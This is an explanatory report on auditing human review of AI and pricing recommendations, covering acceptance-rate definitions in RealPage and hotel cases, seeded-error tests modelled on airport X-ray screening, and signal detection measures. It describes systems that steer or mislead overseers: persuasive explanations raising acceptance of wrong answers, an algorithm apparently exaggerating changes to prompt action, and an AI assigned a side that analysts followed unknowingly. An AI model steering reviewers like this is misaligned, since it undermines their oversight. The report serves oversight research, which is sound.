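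An experiment on simpler decisions supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, but much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't change. The extremely persuasive style had less effect on agreement, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A vendor can therefore raise acceptance without using persuasive language.

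The participants weren't experts, and they were told after each answer whether they were right. Few working reviewers get that feedback. Experts might be harder to sway, though the evaluators at MIT Solve were experienced.

The content of an explanation seems to matter more than its tone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of answers people judged correct that were wrong. Explanations that argued only for the answer produced a very high rate, while those that gave both its merits and its weaknesses produced the lowest. The false-trust rate also depends on how often the system errs, so a low rate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything has a false-trust rate of only 5% and a catch rate of zero. A vendor could report only the false-trust rate.

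A buyer could ask for rationales that include the strongest evidence against the recommendation and cite the page of the file where the reviewer can check it. A rationale might not describe how the system reached its recommendation, so its value lies in what the reviewer can verify. The deployer can test whether it helps by removing it from a random half of cases and comparing how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations. If the rationale raises only the acceptance rate, it is persuading reviewers without helping them catch errors.

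### When acceptance is a fair training signal

Code completion is close to the best case for human review. The programmer already knows roughly what the next line should do and can ignore a bad suggestion by continuing to type. They also have to deal with the result, at least until the code runs. Under those conditions, reviewers reject far more wrong suggestions than right ones, and the model is rewarded mostly for being useful.

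Insurance denials are close to the worst case for training a model on whether reviewers accept its recommendations. The reviewer may not have opened the file, rejecting the recommendation takes longer than accepting it, a manager may be counting rejections, and the patient suffers if the denial is wrong. Acceptances therefore partly reflect the employer's targets, and a model trained on them would learn to fit those targets. Waiting to see whether patients appeal helps less than it might seem to, because training would count every patient who gave up as a success.

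Before letting a vendor train on its reviewers' decisions, a deployer should find out which logged events count as acceptances. Auto-accepted recommendations shouldn't count, and neither should decisions made faster than anyone could read the case. An acceptance that someone later reverses should count as an error. For decisions where mistakes stay hidden, the deployer could instead pay experts to review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations, and let the vendor train only on their answers. At 30 minutes each, 200 cases would take 100 hours, which is how long Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 denials.

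## Read the acceptance rate: evidence from pricing software

An acceptance rate is easy to compute from a log, but to judge from it who is really deciding, an auditor also needs to know how close a decision must be to the recommendation to count as accepted, and what people would have decided without the recommendation. Vendors and critics both use these rates to argue about whether customers are in charge, with vendors citing low rates and critics citing high ones.

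### RealPage's rate, from under 50% to over 90%

In October 2022, former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's suggested rents. Ryan Kimura, a former executive, said property staff typically pushed back on 10–20% of suggestions, and that managers who approved everything "basically have a blindfold on and are pushing a button." In an FAQ from the same month, RealPage called it "common and expected" for a landlord to follow 80–95% of recommendations. The District of Columbia's attorney general alleged in 2023 that landlords followed more than 90%.

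In June 2024, RealPage gave a very different number, saying landlords accepted less than 50% of recommendations for new leases, Multifamily Dive reported. By then, renters and attorneys general had filed more than 30 lawsuits over rent software. RealPage's statement called the true rates "far lower than has been falsely alleged".

The Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) shows how most of these figures could be true at once. RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of the recommended rent. By that definition, landlords accepted an average of 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. But nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

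The 85% figure falls inside the FAQ's range of 80–95%, so RealPage may have been using a looser definition of acceptance in 2022. It may also have been including lease renewals, or describing what it hoped customers would do. A high rate made the product look useful in 2022, but by 2024 it helped the plaintiffs. RealPage could honestly halve its figure by choosing a different definition. Reporters can also switch definitions by accident. In *Data debate*, Boisseau (2025) writes that the plaintiffs claim landlords accept the recommendations most of the time, which matches the complaint only if rents more than 1% away from the recommendation count as accepted.

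The wider the tolerance, the more refusals count as acceptances. If the software recommends $2,000 a month and the manager charges $1,900, the tenant saves $1,200 a year, but the rent is still within 5% of the recommendation.

RealPage's definition also compares prices, so a rent that auto-accept approved counts the same as one a manager chose. Suppose auto-accept approves 30 of 100 recommendations and managers accept 15 of the other 70. The acceptance rate is 45%, though the managers refused almost four in five of the recommendations they reviewed. One customer told Boisseau he wished RealPage would remove auto-accept because it tends to make property managers lazy, and his own company now limits its use.

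A national average can also hide big differences between landlords. RealPage says acceptance rates vary widely, and an average of 45% could come from some landlords accepting nearly every recommendation and others almost none.

### Testing the 85%

The plaintiffs cite the 85% as a sign of how strongly the software influences rents. But a manager who never looked at the recommendations might also set rents within 5% of most of them, because rents usually change little from one day to the next.

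The complaint contains some clues about the size of the changes. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal chances to raise rent by $50 in a day instead of $10. If the rent is $2,000 and the manager ignores the $50 increase, the rent stays 2.4% below the recommendation. If she ignores the $10 increase, it stays 0.5% below, and RealPage's definition counts her refusal as an acceptance. The default limits on auto-accept, 3% a day and 8% a week, also suggest that most daily changes are under 3%, since otherwise the feature would approve few of them.

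The complaint doesn't give the typical gap between recommended and existing rents, so the table below uses two sets of assumptions. In both, the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero. The middle column assumes that managers ignore every recommendation and that the standard deviation is 3%. The last column assumes that managers copy 30% of recommendations exactly and ignore the rest, with a standard deviation of 4%.

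| Final rent is within | Amended complaint | Managers ignore everything | Managers copy 30% and ignore the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the recommendation | 40–50% | 26% | 44% |
| 2.5% | Nearly 60% | 60% | 63% |
| 5% | More than 85% | 90% | 85% |

Managers who ignored the software completely could match the 85% figure. They would fall short only on the narrowest measure, so the 40–50% figure is better evidence of influence than the 85%. The results in the last column are close to all three published figures, even though the software has no effect on 70% of rents in that scenario.

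These assumptions may be wrong, and it matters a lot whether each new recommendation starts from the rent the landlord actually charges or from the software's earlier figure. If it starts from the earlier figure, the software could keep raising its recommendation by $10 a day while the manager holds the rent at $2,000, and the gap would pass 5% on the 11th day. A manager who ignored the software for months could then miss most recommendations by more than 5%, and an 85% rate would be harder to explain without some influence.

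RealPage or a landlord could settle much of this from existing logs by counting how often yesterday's rent was already within 1%, 2.5% or 5% of today's recommendation. If it was already within 5% in 80% of cases, the 85% figure shows very little. They could also look only at recommendations more than 5% away from the current rent, because a manager can't land within 5% of those by leaving the rent unchanged.

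The best baseline would come from an experiment. For a random set of properties, the software would record its recommendations without showing them to anyone. If 50% of rents there were still within 5% of the recommendation, compared with 85% elsewhere, seeing the recommendation would account for about 35 of those 85 percentage points. The trial should hide recommendations for weeks at a time, since a manager who saw yesterday's figure will probably remember it.

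### Partial acceptance and anchoring

A manager can also partly follow a recommendation. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, told ProPublica that the software recommended steep increases and leasing slowed sharply. After the staff objected, the landlord raised rents more gradually. In hindsight, she thought the staff had been right about some of the rents and might have been wrong about others. A log that recorded only acceptances and refusals could show those gradual increases as refusals, even though the software's recommendations had prompted them.

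Even a manager who means to reject a recommendation may be influenced by it. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. To measure the total influence, an auditor would need to know the price the manager would have chosen unaided. If that price is u, the recommendation is r and the final price is p, the share of the distance that the manager moved is:

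(p − u) ÷ (r − u)

Suppose the software recommends a rent of $2,100. A manager who would otherwise have charged $2,000 settles on $2,060. She has moved 60% of the way to the recommendation, but under RealPage's definition this is a refusal. A colleague who had $2,095 in mind charges the full $2,100, which counts as an acceptance even though the software changed the rent he set by only $5.

One RealPage employee argued that the gap between the recommended and final rents measured adoption better than the acceptance rate did. The gap does reflect partial acceptance, but it has the same problem with small changes, because a manager who does nothing will usually leave a small gap.

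The complaint adds that the acceptance rate does not measure the cumulative effect of accepted increases. If the software recommends a 1% increase on 20 mornings and the manager accepts every other one, her acceptance rate is 50%, but the rent still rises by more than 10%.

### Hotel prices

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) uses the kind of log an auditor would want, covering nine hotels over about 14 months. For each day, the log shows the recommended and actual price of each room type for each arrival date. The software came from a European company that charges hotels a fixed fee and advertises how much it has raised other customers' revenue.

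Managers changed each price only about once every 35 days, while the software's recommendations changed about once a week. Even when a recommendation had moved by at least 10%, they changed the price on only about one day in seven. When they did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, or 95% of the time if it had moved by more than 10%. These copy rates can make the managers' review look like rubber-stamping because they leave out the times managers kept the old price.

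The same log therefore supports very different acceptance rates. On an average day, managers changed just under 4% of the prices, so they copied a recommendation for only about 3% of all prices. Many of the other prices needed no change, but some were out of date because nobody had checked them. The 84% also comes from a subset of the data in which the hotel's price had previously matched the recommendation. Across all the data, the figure averages 66.5% and ranges from about 50% to 93% between hotels.

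Garcia and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of effort. A manager first sees the current price and the recommendation, and can leave the price alone without any effort. Thinking about it briefly takes a little effort and brings to mind something relevant, such as the chef being on leave. The manager can then copy the recommendation with one click, or think harder and enter a different price on another screen. Busy managers mostly do nothing, and when a large recommended change gets their attention, copying it is the quickest way to respond.

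This gives the vendor a reason to exaggerate. A larger recommended change is more likely to prompt a busy manager to act, and the vendor wants prices to change more often than managers do. The managers seem to expect the exaggeration. When the software recommended a 10% increase and they set the price themselves, they raised it by only about 7% on average. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software overstates the right change by about 20%, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from 5% to 50%.

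If the price of a $100 room should rise to $105, an algorithm that exaggerates the increase by 20% recommends $106. A manager who copies the recommendation charges a dollar too much, and the log records an acceptance. Garcia and colleagues never saw the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from the managers' behaviour. Their inference still gives buyers a reason to ask whether a vendor adjusts its recommendations to get a response.

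According to the model, the managers' decisions reduced the hotels' losses from mispricing by only 1–2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set every price would have reduced those losses by 4–36%, and about 80% of the gain over the managers' decisions would have come from updating prices more often. The managers often had useful information that the software lacked, but using it took more effort than they were willing to put in.

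In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a class action over hotel prices on the Las Vegas Strip, the plaintiffs alleged that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations from Cendyn's software. A federal judge still dismissed the case in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The appeal was about whether the hotels' licences for the software restrained trade, so the courts never tested the 90% figure or examined how carefully anyone reviewed the prices.

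### Markdowns at Zara

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied software that recommends clearance prices at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. A pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations willingly, because their pay rose with revenue. In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

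These rates count only exact matches, so they avoid the problem of tolerance, but they still need a baseline. Zara's rules didn't allow price increases during a sale, and the median markdown the software recommended was zero, so at least half of its recommendations were to leave the price unchanged. A manager who never changed a price would have followed at least half of the recommendations, more than the franchise managers did.

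Many of the refusals were markdowns that the software had advised against. Managers had been used to cutting prices to clear stock before the sale ended, and they kept doing so after the software arrived, even though the new aim was to maximise revenue. They were more likely to depart from a recommendation when stock was selling slowly. The screen still showed the old stock figures, which may have encouraged the habit.

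Zara then changed the screen to show the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the software's recommendations. When Zara also added a reference point to help them interpret the number, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the changes helped increase revenue as well as adherence, which is a much better argument for a redesign than a higher acceptance rate alone.

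They also acknowledge that when a manager's price matches the recommendation, no acceptance log can show whether the software persuaded the manager or the manager already had that price in mind.

### Whether overrides help

A company can test whether people improve on the software by comparing results with and without their overrides. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes how a car-parts retailer did this. Its merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. New products have little sales history for software to learn from, so merchants may know more about them.

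A single acceptance target would have been a mistake at that retailer, because pushing every merchant to accept more recommendations would have helped with old products but hurt with new ones.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. Algorithms set its prices by default, and category managers can override them with a larger discount. Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices but about 15% of revenue. Zalando's acceptance rate is therefore about 93% by number of prices and about 85% by revenue. An auditor should ask for both figures, because reviewers may be concentrating on the decisions that matter most.

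The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers used an algorithm to predict which overrides would do badly and blocked a random selection of those, and profits rose. In the second, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked overrides of all kinds. Revenue fell, but profit did not change significantly. Overrides that the algorithm predicted would do well did increase profits.

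So Zalando's managers made both good and bad overrides, and the company could partly tell them apart in advance. It could keep the good ones without asking managers to agree with the software more often. But a filter like this is risky when the vendor controls it, because the company that wrote the recommendations would then decide which objections could take effect. Zalando, by contrast, built its own tools and could check the results against its own profits.

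Zalando had a second layer of review, in which pricing managers approved the category managers' overrides in batches that could contain thousands of products. They checked only whether the overall discount fitted each country's limits, so counting their approvals as reviews of individual prices would badly overstate how much people checked.

Overrides may also be rare simply because people haven't started using their authority. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers began to do so only after two months. An auditor looking at those first two months would have seen almost complete agreement with head office.

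### When a high rate is right

If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer will accept 95% of its recommendations. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, and most of those commands are probably harmless. A reviewer whose acceptance rate is far below the system's accuracy is rejecting many correct recommendations.

Camden, a large landlord, tested an early version of YieldStar on townhouses in Houston while construction had closed the street behind them. The leasing staff wanted to cut the rents, but the software recommended raising them. A consultant who worked with Camden told ProPublica that the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. RealPage itself gives roadworks as an example of something a landlord may know about that the software doesn't. The staff knew about the construction but overestimated how much it would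 deter tenants. This is one story from people who favoured the software, but it shows that having extra information isn't enough to justify an override.

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, provides stronger evidence. It covers 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and after a company introduced it, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, but those who made more of these exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been spotting qualities that the test missed, their exceptions should have improved the results.

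The companies didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, and length of employment is only one measure of a good hire. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that frequent overrides are a sign of good judgment. Columbia Business School reports similar evidence on pricing, with an estimate that one company could have earned up to 27% more profit by optimising prices centrally for each market than by leaving discretion to local staff. The company didn't test the estimate by changing its prices.

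Other evidence favours the reviewers. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers working with an algorithm, found suggestive evidence that students did better because advisers used their own judgment. Advisers who talk to students learn things that aren't in the data, while managers choosing between job applicants may mostly be adding personal preferences.

Most of the pricing studies measure an override's effect on the company's profit or revenue, but not on its customers. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm? (2025)*, people could decide whether to use a pricing algorithm and when to override it. This greatly reduced the algorithm's potential to raise market prices, and in some cases reversed it. An override that costs the company money can still help its customers, so an auditor first needs to decide whom the review is meant to protect.

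### What public-sector rates can show

Public bodies also report very high acceptance rates. Advisers in Poland's employment service changed the algorithm's category for a jobseeker in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that they disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. For VioGén, the Spanish police system for domestic violence, the figure is 5%.

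These numbers can't show that a review works, but with an estimate of the system's error rate they can show that it doesn't. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the total number of recommendations they override. If a is the acceptance rate and q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the catch rate can't be higher than:

(1 − a) ÷ q

The table applies this to the three systems, assuming different error rates because the true ones are unknown.

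| System | Share overridden | Highest possible catch rate if 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish jobseeker profiling | 0.58% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 64% | 32% | 16% |
| VioGén | 5% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

If even one in 20 of the Polish categories was wrong, advisers corrected at most about one error in eight. VioGén's rate is harder to interpret, because if 5% of its assessments were wrong, the officers could have caught every error or none.

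A low override rate can understate how much staff contributed, because they may influence the result before it appears. Polish advisers and Spanish police officers enter answers that the algorithm then scores. If they notice something unusual and account for it in their answers, they don't need to override the result. An auditor should find out who supplies the inputs and whether anyone changes them after seeing a score.

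The same reasoning works in the other direction when overrides are very common. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an electronics company whose staff were overriding more than 80% of its system's stock recommendations a year after the system arrived. Even if half of all the system's recommendations were wrong, the staff must have overridden at least 60% of the right ones.

### Two reviewers who both accept 95%

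Between those extremes, the acceptance rate is almost useless for judging the quality of a review. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and each refuses 50. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, but Anna reads the cases and catches 40 of the errors, while Ben refuses at random and would catch two or three on average.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused | 40 | 2 or 3 |
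| Right recommendations refused | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 10 | 47 or 48 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

Someone who re-examined 20 of each reviewer's refusals would soon tell Anna from Ben, because about 16 of Anna's would be justified, compared with one of Ben's.

Finding the errors Anna missed is much harder. Only ten of her 950 acceptances are wrong, so a random sample of 20 would probably contain none of them. Someone would have to re-examine 475 acceptances to find even five errors on average.

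## Test the review with known errors

A deployer can avoid that search by using seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and puts in the queue among the real ones. The share of seeded errors that reviewers override estimates their catch rate. If Anna's employer had seeded 50 errors, it could have estimated how many she misses without rereading any of her 950 acceptances.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

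Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for decades. In a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and logs whether the screener presses the button for a suspicious item. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator would soon bring the system to checkpoints. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* cites a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

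The most useful evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software planted a fake threat in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that it did this. Anyone who pressed the button to report a threat learned at once whether it was fake and, if it was, examined the bag again without it.

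The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item, roughly the difference between 79% and 85%. But screeners caught a higher share of the planted images than of the real items. A seeded-error score is therefore a fair way to compare reviewers or periods, but it probably overstates how many real errors reviewers catch.

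The data covered only hits and misses on planted items, so they don't show how often screeners flagged harmless bags.

### Running the test

The deployer first has to define an error. One way is to have two experts decide each case from the information on the reviewer's screen, without seeing the AI's recommendation. If both reach the same answer and the recommendation contradicts it, the recommendation counts as an error. If the experts disagree, the case is a judgment call and doesn't belong in the test. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, advises organisations to write a test plan with the criteria, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. Setting the target before the test prevents the deployer from choosing one that the results already meet.

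The seeded errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. Mistakes the system has already made are a good source, with names and details changed. But the deployer only knows about the mistakes somebody noticed, which tend to be easier to spot. Experts can find harder ones by checking a random sample of accepted cases.

Seeded errors can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found visible flaws or an implausible scene in 34% of planted images. In some, the weapon seemed to float or to pass through the heel of a shoe. The problem affected 8% of images where the item was inside a bag and 65% of those where it was among loose objects in a tray. In an office, reviewers might recognize a planted case by an out-of-sequence case number or a file with no earlier correspondence.

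The deployer also has to ensure that no seeded error takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it. That requires a block after the approval button, like the one that kept the planted commands from running in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment. If the seeded error replaced a real recommendation, someone still has to review the real one, just as the screener looks at the bag again. At the end of each day, someone should check every seeded case against a list. The vendor may have to build the feature, but it shouldn't see the list, because it could then make those cases stand out on the screen.

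Seeded errors should go through auto-accept like any other recommendation. If auto-accept approves 80% of them and reviewers catch 80% of the rest, the whole process catches only 16%.

The deployer can measure the false-override rate by including recommendations that the same experts have confirmed are right. This matters because reviewers can also trust the system too little. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of more than 225 radiologists. Giving the radiologists the tool did not change their average accuracy, because they gave it too little attention.

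Finally, the deployer should repeat the test at random times through the shift. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray monitor before a break or a different task. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) found that screeners in a laboratory kept up their performance for a full hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study, screeners' hit rate fell over time only when they viewed many images per minute. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes another airport study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a heavy workload. The log should therefore record how fast each reviewer was working and the time of day.

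### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch 25 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 50%, but chance alone could have moved it by about 14 percentage points either way. The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the measured catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors. Because of the square root, halving the margin to 7 points takes four times as many errors, or 200.

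The margin-of-error formula fails when reviewers catch every error, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that reviewers miss none of n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when m is about 3 ÷ n. So if reviewers miss none of 50 errors, their true miss rate is probably below 6%, and if they miss none of 200, it is probably below 1.5%.

These margins hold only if the test uses 200 different errors. Showing each of ten errors to 20 people gives much less information, because the result depends heavily on how hard those ten are.

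A sample large enough to judge a team may be far too small to judge its members. If ten reviewers share 200 seeded errors, each sees 20, and the margin of error for one person is about 22 percentage points. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reaching 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 planted images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average, before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.9 took 481 on average, and no screener had seen enough images for that in the last half-year.

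A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day, 3% of them seeded with known errors, needs nearly seven weeks to see 100 of those errors. A team of ten would see 200 between them in about seven working days.

The deployer can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors and have overridden 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and about 20 took effect. If the real errors are harder to catch than the seeded ones and reviewers catch only 50% of them, there were about 60, and about 30 took effect.

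### Spotting errors and deciding to refuse

Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% to 50% after a software update. Reviewers may have become worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may just want stronger evidence before they refuse. Signal detection theory, which Scurich (2022) traces to work on radar in the Second World War, separates these two explanations. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the threshold is how much evidence they need before they act. With c as the catch rate and f as the false-override rate:

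sensitivity = Z(c) − Z(f)

threshold = −½ × [Z(c) + Z(f)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The three reviewers below all have a sensitivity of 1.68. Each sees 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

| Evidence needed to refuse | Threshold | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors caught | Right recommendations refused |
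|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some doubt | 0 | 80% | 20% | 40 | 190 |
| Strong doubt | 0.84 | 50% | 4.6% | 25 | 44 |
| Near certainty | 1.68 | 20% | 0.6% | 10 | 5 or 6 |

These reviewers are equally good at spotting errors, so training them to spot errors wouldn't address the difference between them. As with override friction, the best threshold depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. Scurich calls this trade-off a value judgment.

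An interface can move the threshold with little change in sensitivity. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the rates for the two interfaces give sensitivities of 0.31 and 0.38, but thresholds of 0.31 and 0.56. The interface that raised acceptance did so mainly by making people want more evidence before they refused.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

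Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than the control group's when the recommendation came alone, and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation. The fifth group's threshold was close to the control group's, though its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

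If the question were whether a suspect matches the evidence, a lower threshold would mean more false matches, and a company that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice. The participants were members of the public who did 20 puzzles each, so the shift may be a different size in professionals. The lack of significant differences in accuracy also doesn't prove that accuracy was identical.

An auditor should report the catch rate and the false-override rate alongside the sensitivity, because the sensitivity formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong cases. Buser notes that this assumption doesn't hold for X-ray screening. When it fails, a change in threshold can look like a change in sensitivity.

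### Change the screen and keep everything else the same

Seeded errors show how many errors reviewers miss but not whether the vendor's design is responsible. To find out, the deployer can randomly assign cases to different versions of the screen and seed errors in every version.

For example, it can reverse the default for half of the cases, so that doing nothing sends the recommendation for a second look instead of approving it. If acceptance drops from 95% to 70% for both seeded errors and correct recommendations, reviewers are following the default rather than their own judgment. Reviewers using their judgment would reject most seeded errors and accept most correct recommendations under either default.

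Another version can let reviewers refuse a recommendation with a single click, with no form and no message to a supervisor. For example, reviewers might catch 40% of errors on the vendor's screen and wrongly refuse 5% of correct recommendations.

| Catch rate with one-click refusal | False-override rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 5% | The effort of refusing makes little difference |
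| 60% | 7% | The old screen discouraged checking, and reviewers now tell right from wrong better |
| 60% | 13% | Reviewers are no better at spotting errors but refuse on weaker evidence |
| 60% | 25% | Reviewers refuse more and tell right from wrong less well |

In the second row, if 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers miss ten more errors on the vendor's screen and make 19 more needless refusals on the one-click version. The reviewers, workload and pay are the same, so the screen accounts for the difference. With 200 seeded errors on each screen, a 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, and a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

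To get a baseline, the deployer can also withhold the recommendation from some reviewers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the change that advice produced by the largest change it could have produced. Suppose that when the recommendation is right, 60% of reviewers reach the same answer unaided and 80% do when they see it. The recommendation could have changed the answers of the other 40%, and it changed half of them. Suppose that when it is wrong, 20% reach the same wrong answer unaided and 60% do when they see it. It could have changed the answers of the other 80% and again changed half, so these reviewers follow the system as readily when it's wrong as when it's right.

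The same approach can isolate the effect of a label. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish doctors a diagnostic signal and randomly labeled it as either an AI prediction or a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy under both labels. A deployer could similarly hide the vendor's branding or "recommended" badge from half of its reviewers.

### When reviewers know about the test

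Reviewers will probably be more careful than usual if they know they are being tested that week. Airports largely avoid this problem by testing screeners continuously, so screeners know that any item could be planted. A deployer can do the same by telling reviewers that it plants errors throughout the year, without saying when.

Permanent testing also makes errors more common, which weakens the prevalence effect. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a surveillance simulation in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. This is a good reason to keep seeding errors, but the measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. Seeding too many errors can also lead reviewers to flag correct recommendations. Schneier's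 *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes an abstract about a simulated baggage search in which false alarms rose when 98% of trials contained a target.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded errors. The airport's average score rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. They also warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted in it, so they recommend keeping covert tests. A deployer could run an equivalent test by submitting a few fictitious applications through the normal channel.

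Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. If a deployer did the same with its reviewers based on the catch rate alone, it would encourage them to reject AI recommendations needlessly.

### Reviewers' own accounts

Asking reviewers whether they use their own judgment is much cheaper than seeding errors, but the answers can be badly misleading. Anthropic tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that it published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. For each choice of method, both options were defensible, and a coin flip secretly decided which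 one the AI would favour. The AI's instructions were to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four choices of method, the analysts sided with the AI 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even those who had already taken the opposite side switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). None suspected that the AI had been assigned its view. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the AI's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the AI at all. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

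The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it's weaker evidence than the 86% figure, but it suggests that a reviewer can freely reject the system's final recommendation and still be steered by its earlier suggestions.

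The analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the AI, since taking its suggestion does little harm when both options are reasonable and they have no strong view of their own. The study has no wrong answers, so it can't provide a catch rate. The 15% also needs careful interpretation, because analysts explaining their choices can give a sincere reason without saying where they first heard it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. The ownership ratings support this conclusion more directly than the missing mentions do.

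The researchers told the AI to take sides, and the analysts were new to farming data, so the 86% figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary work. But an AI without those instructions isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that such an AI chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

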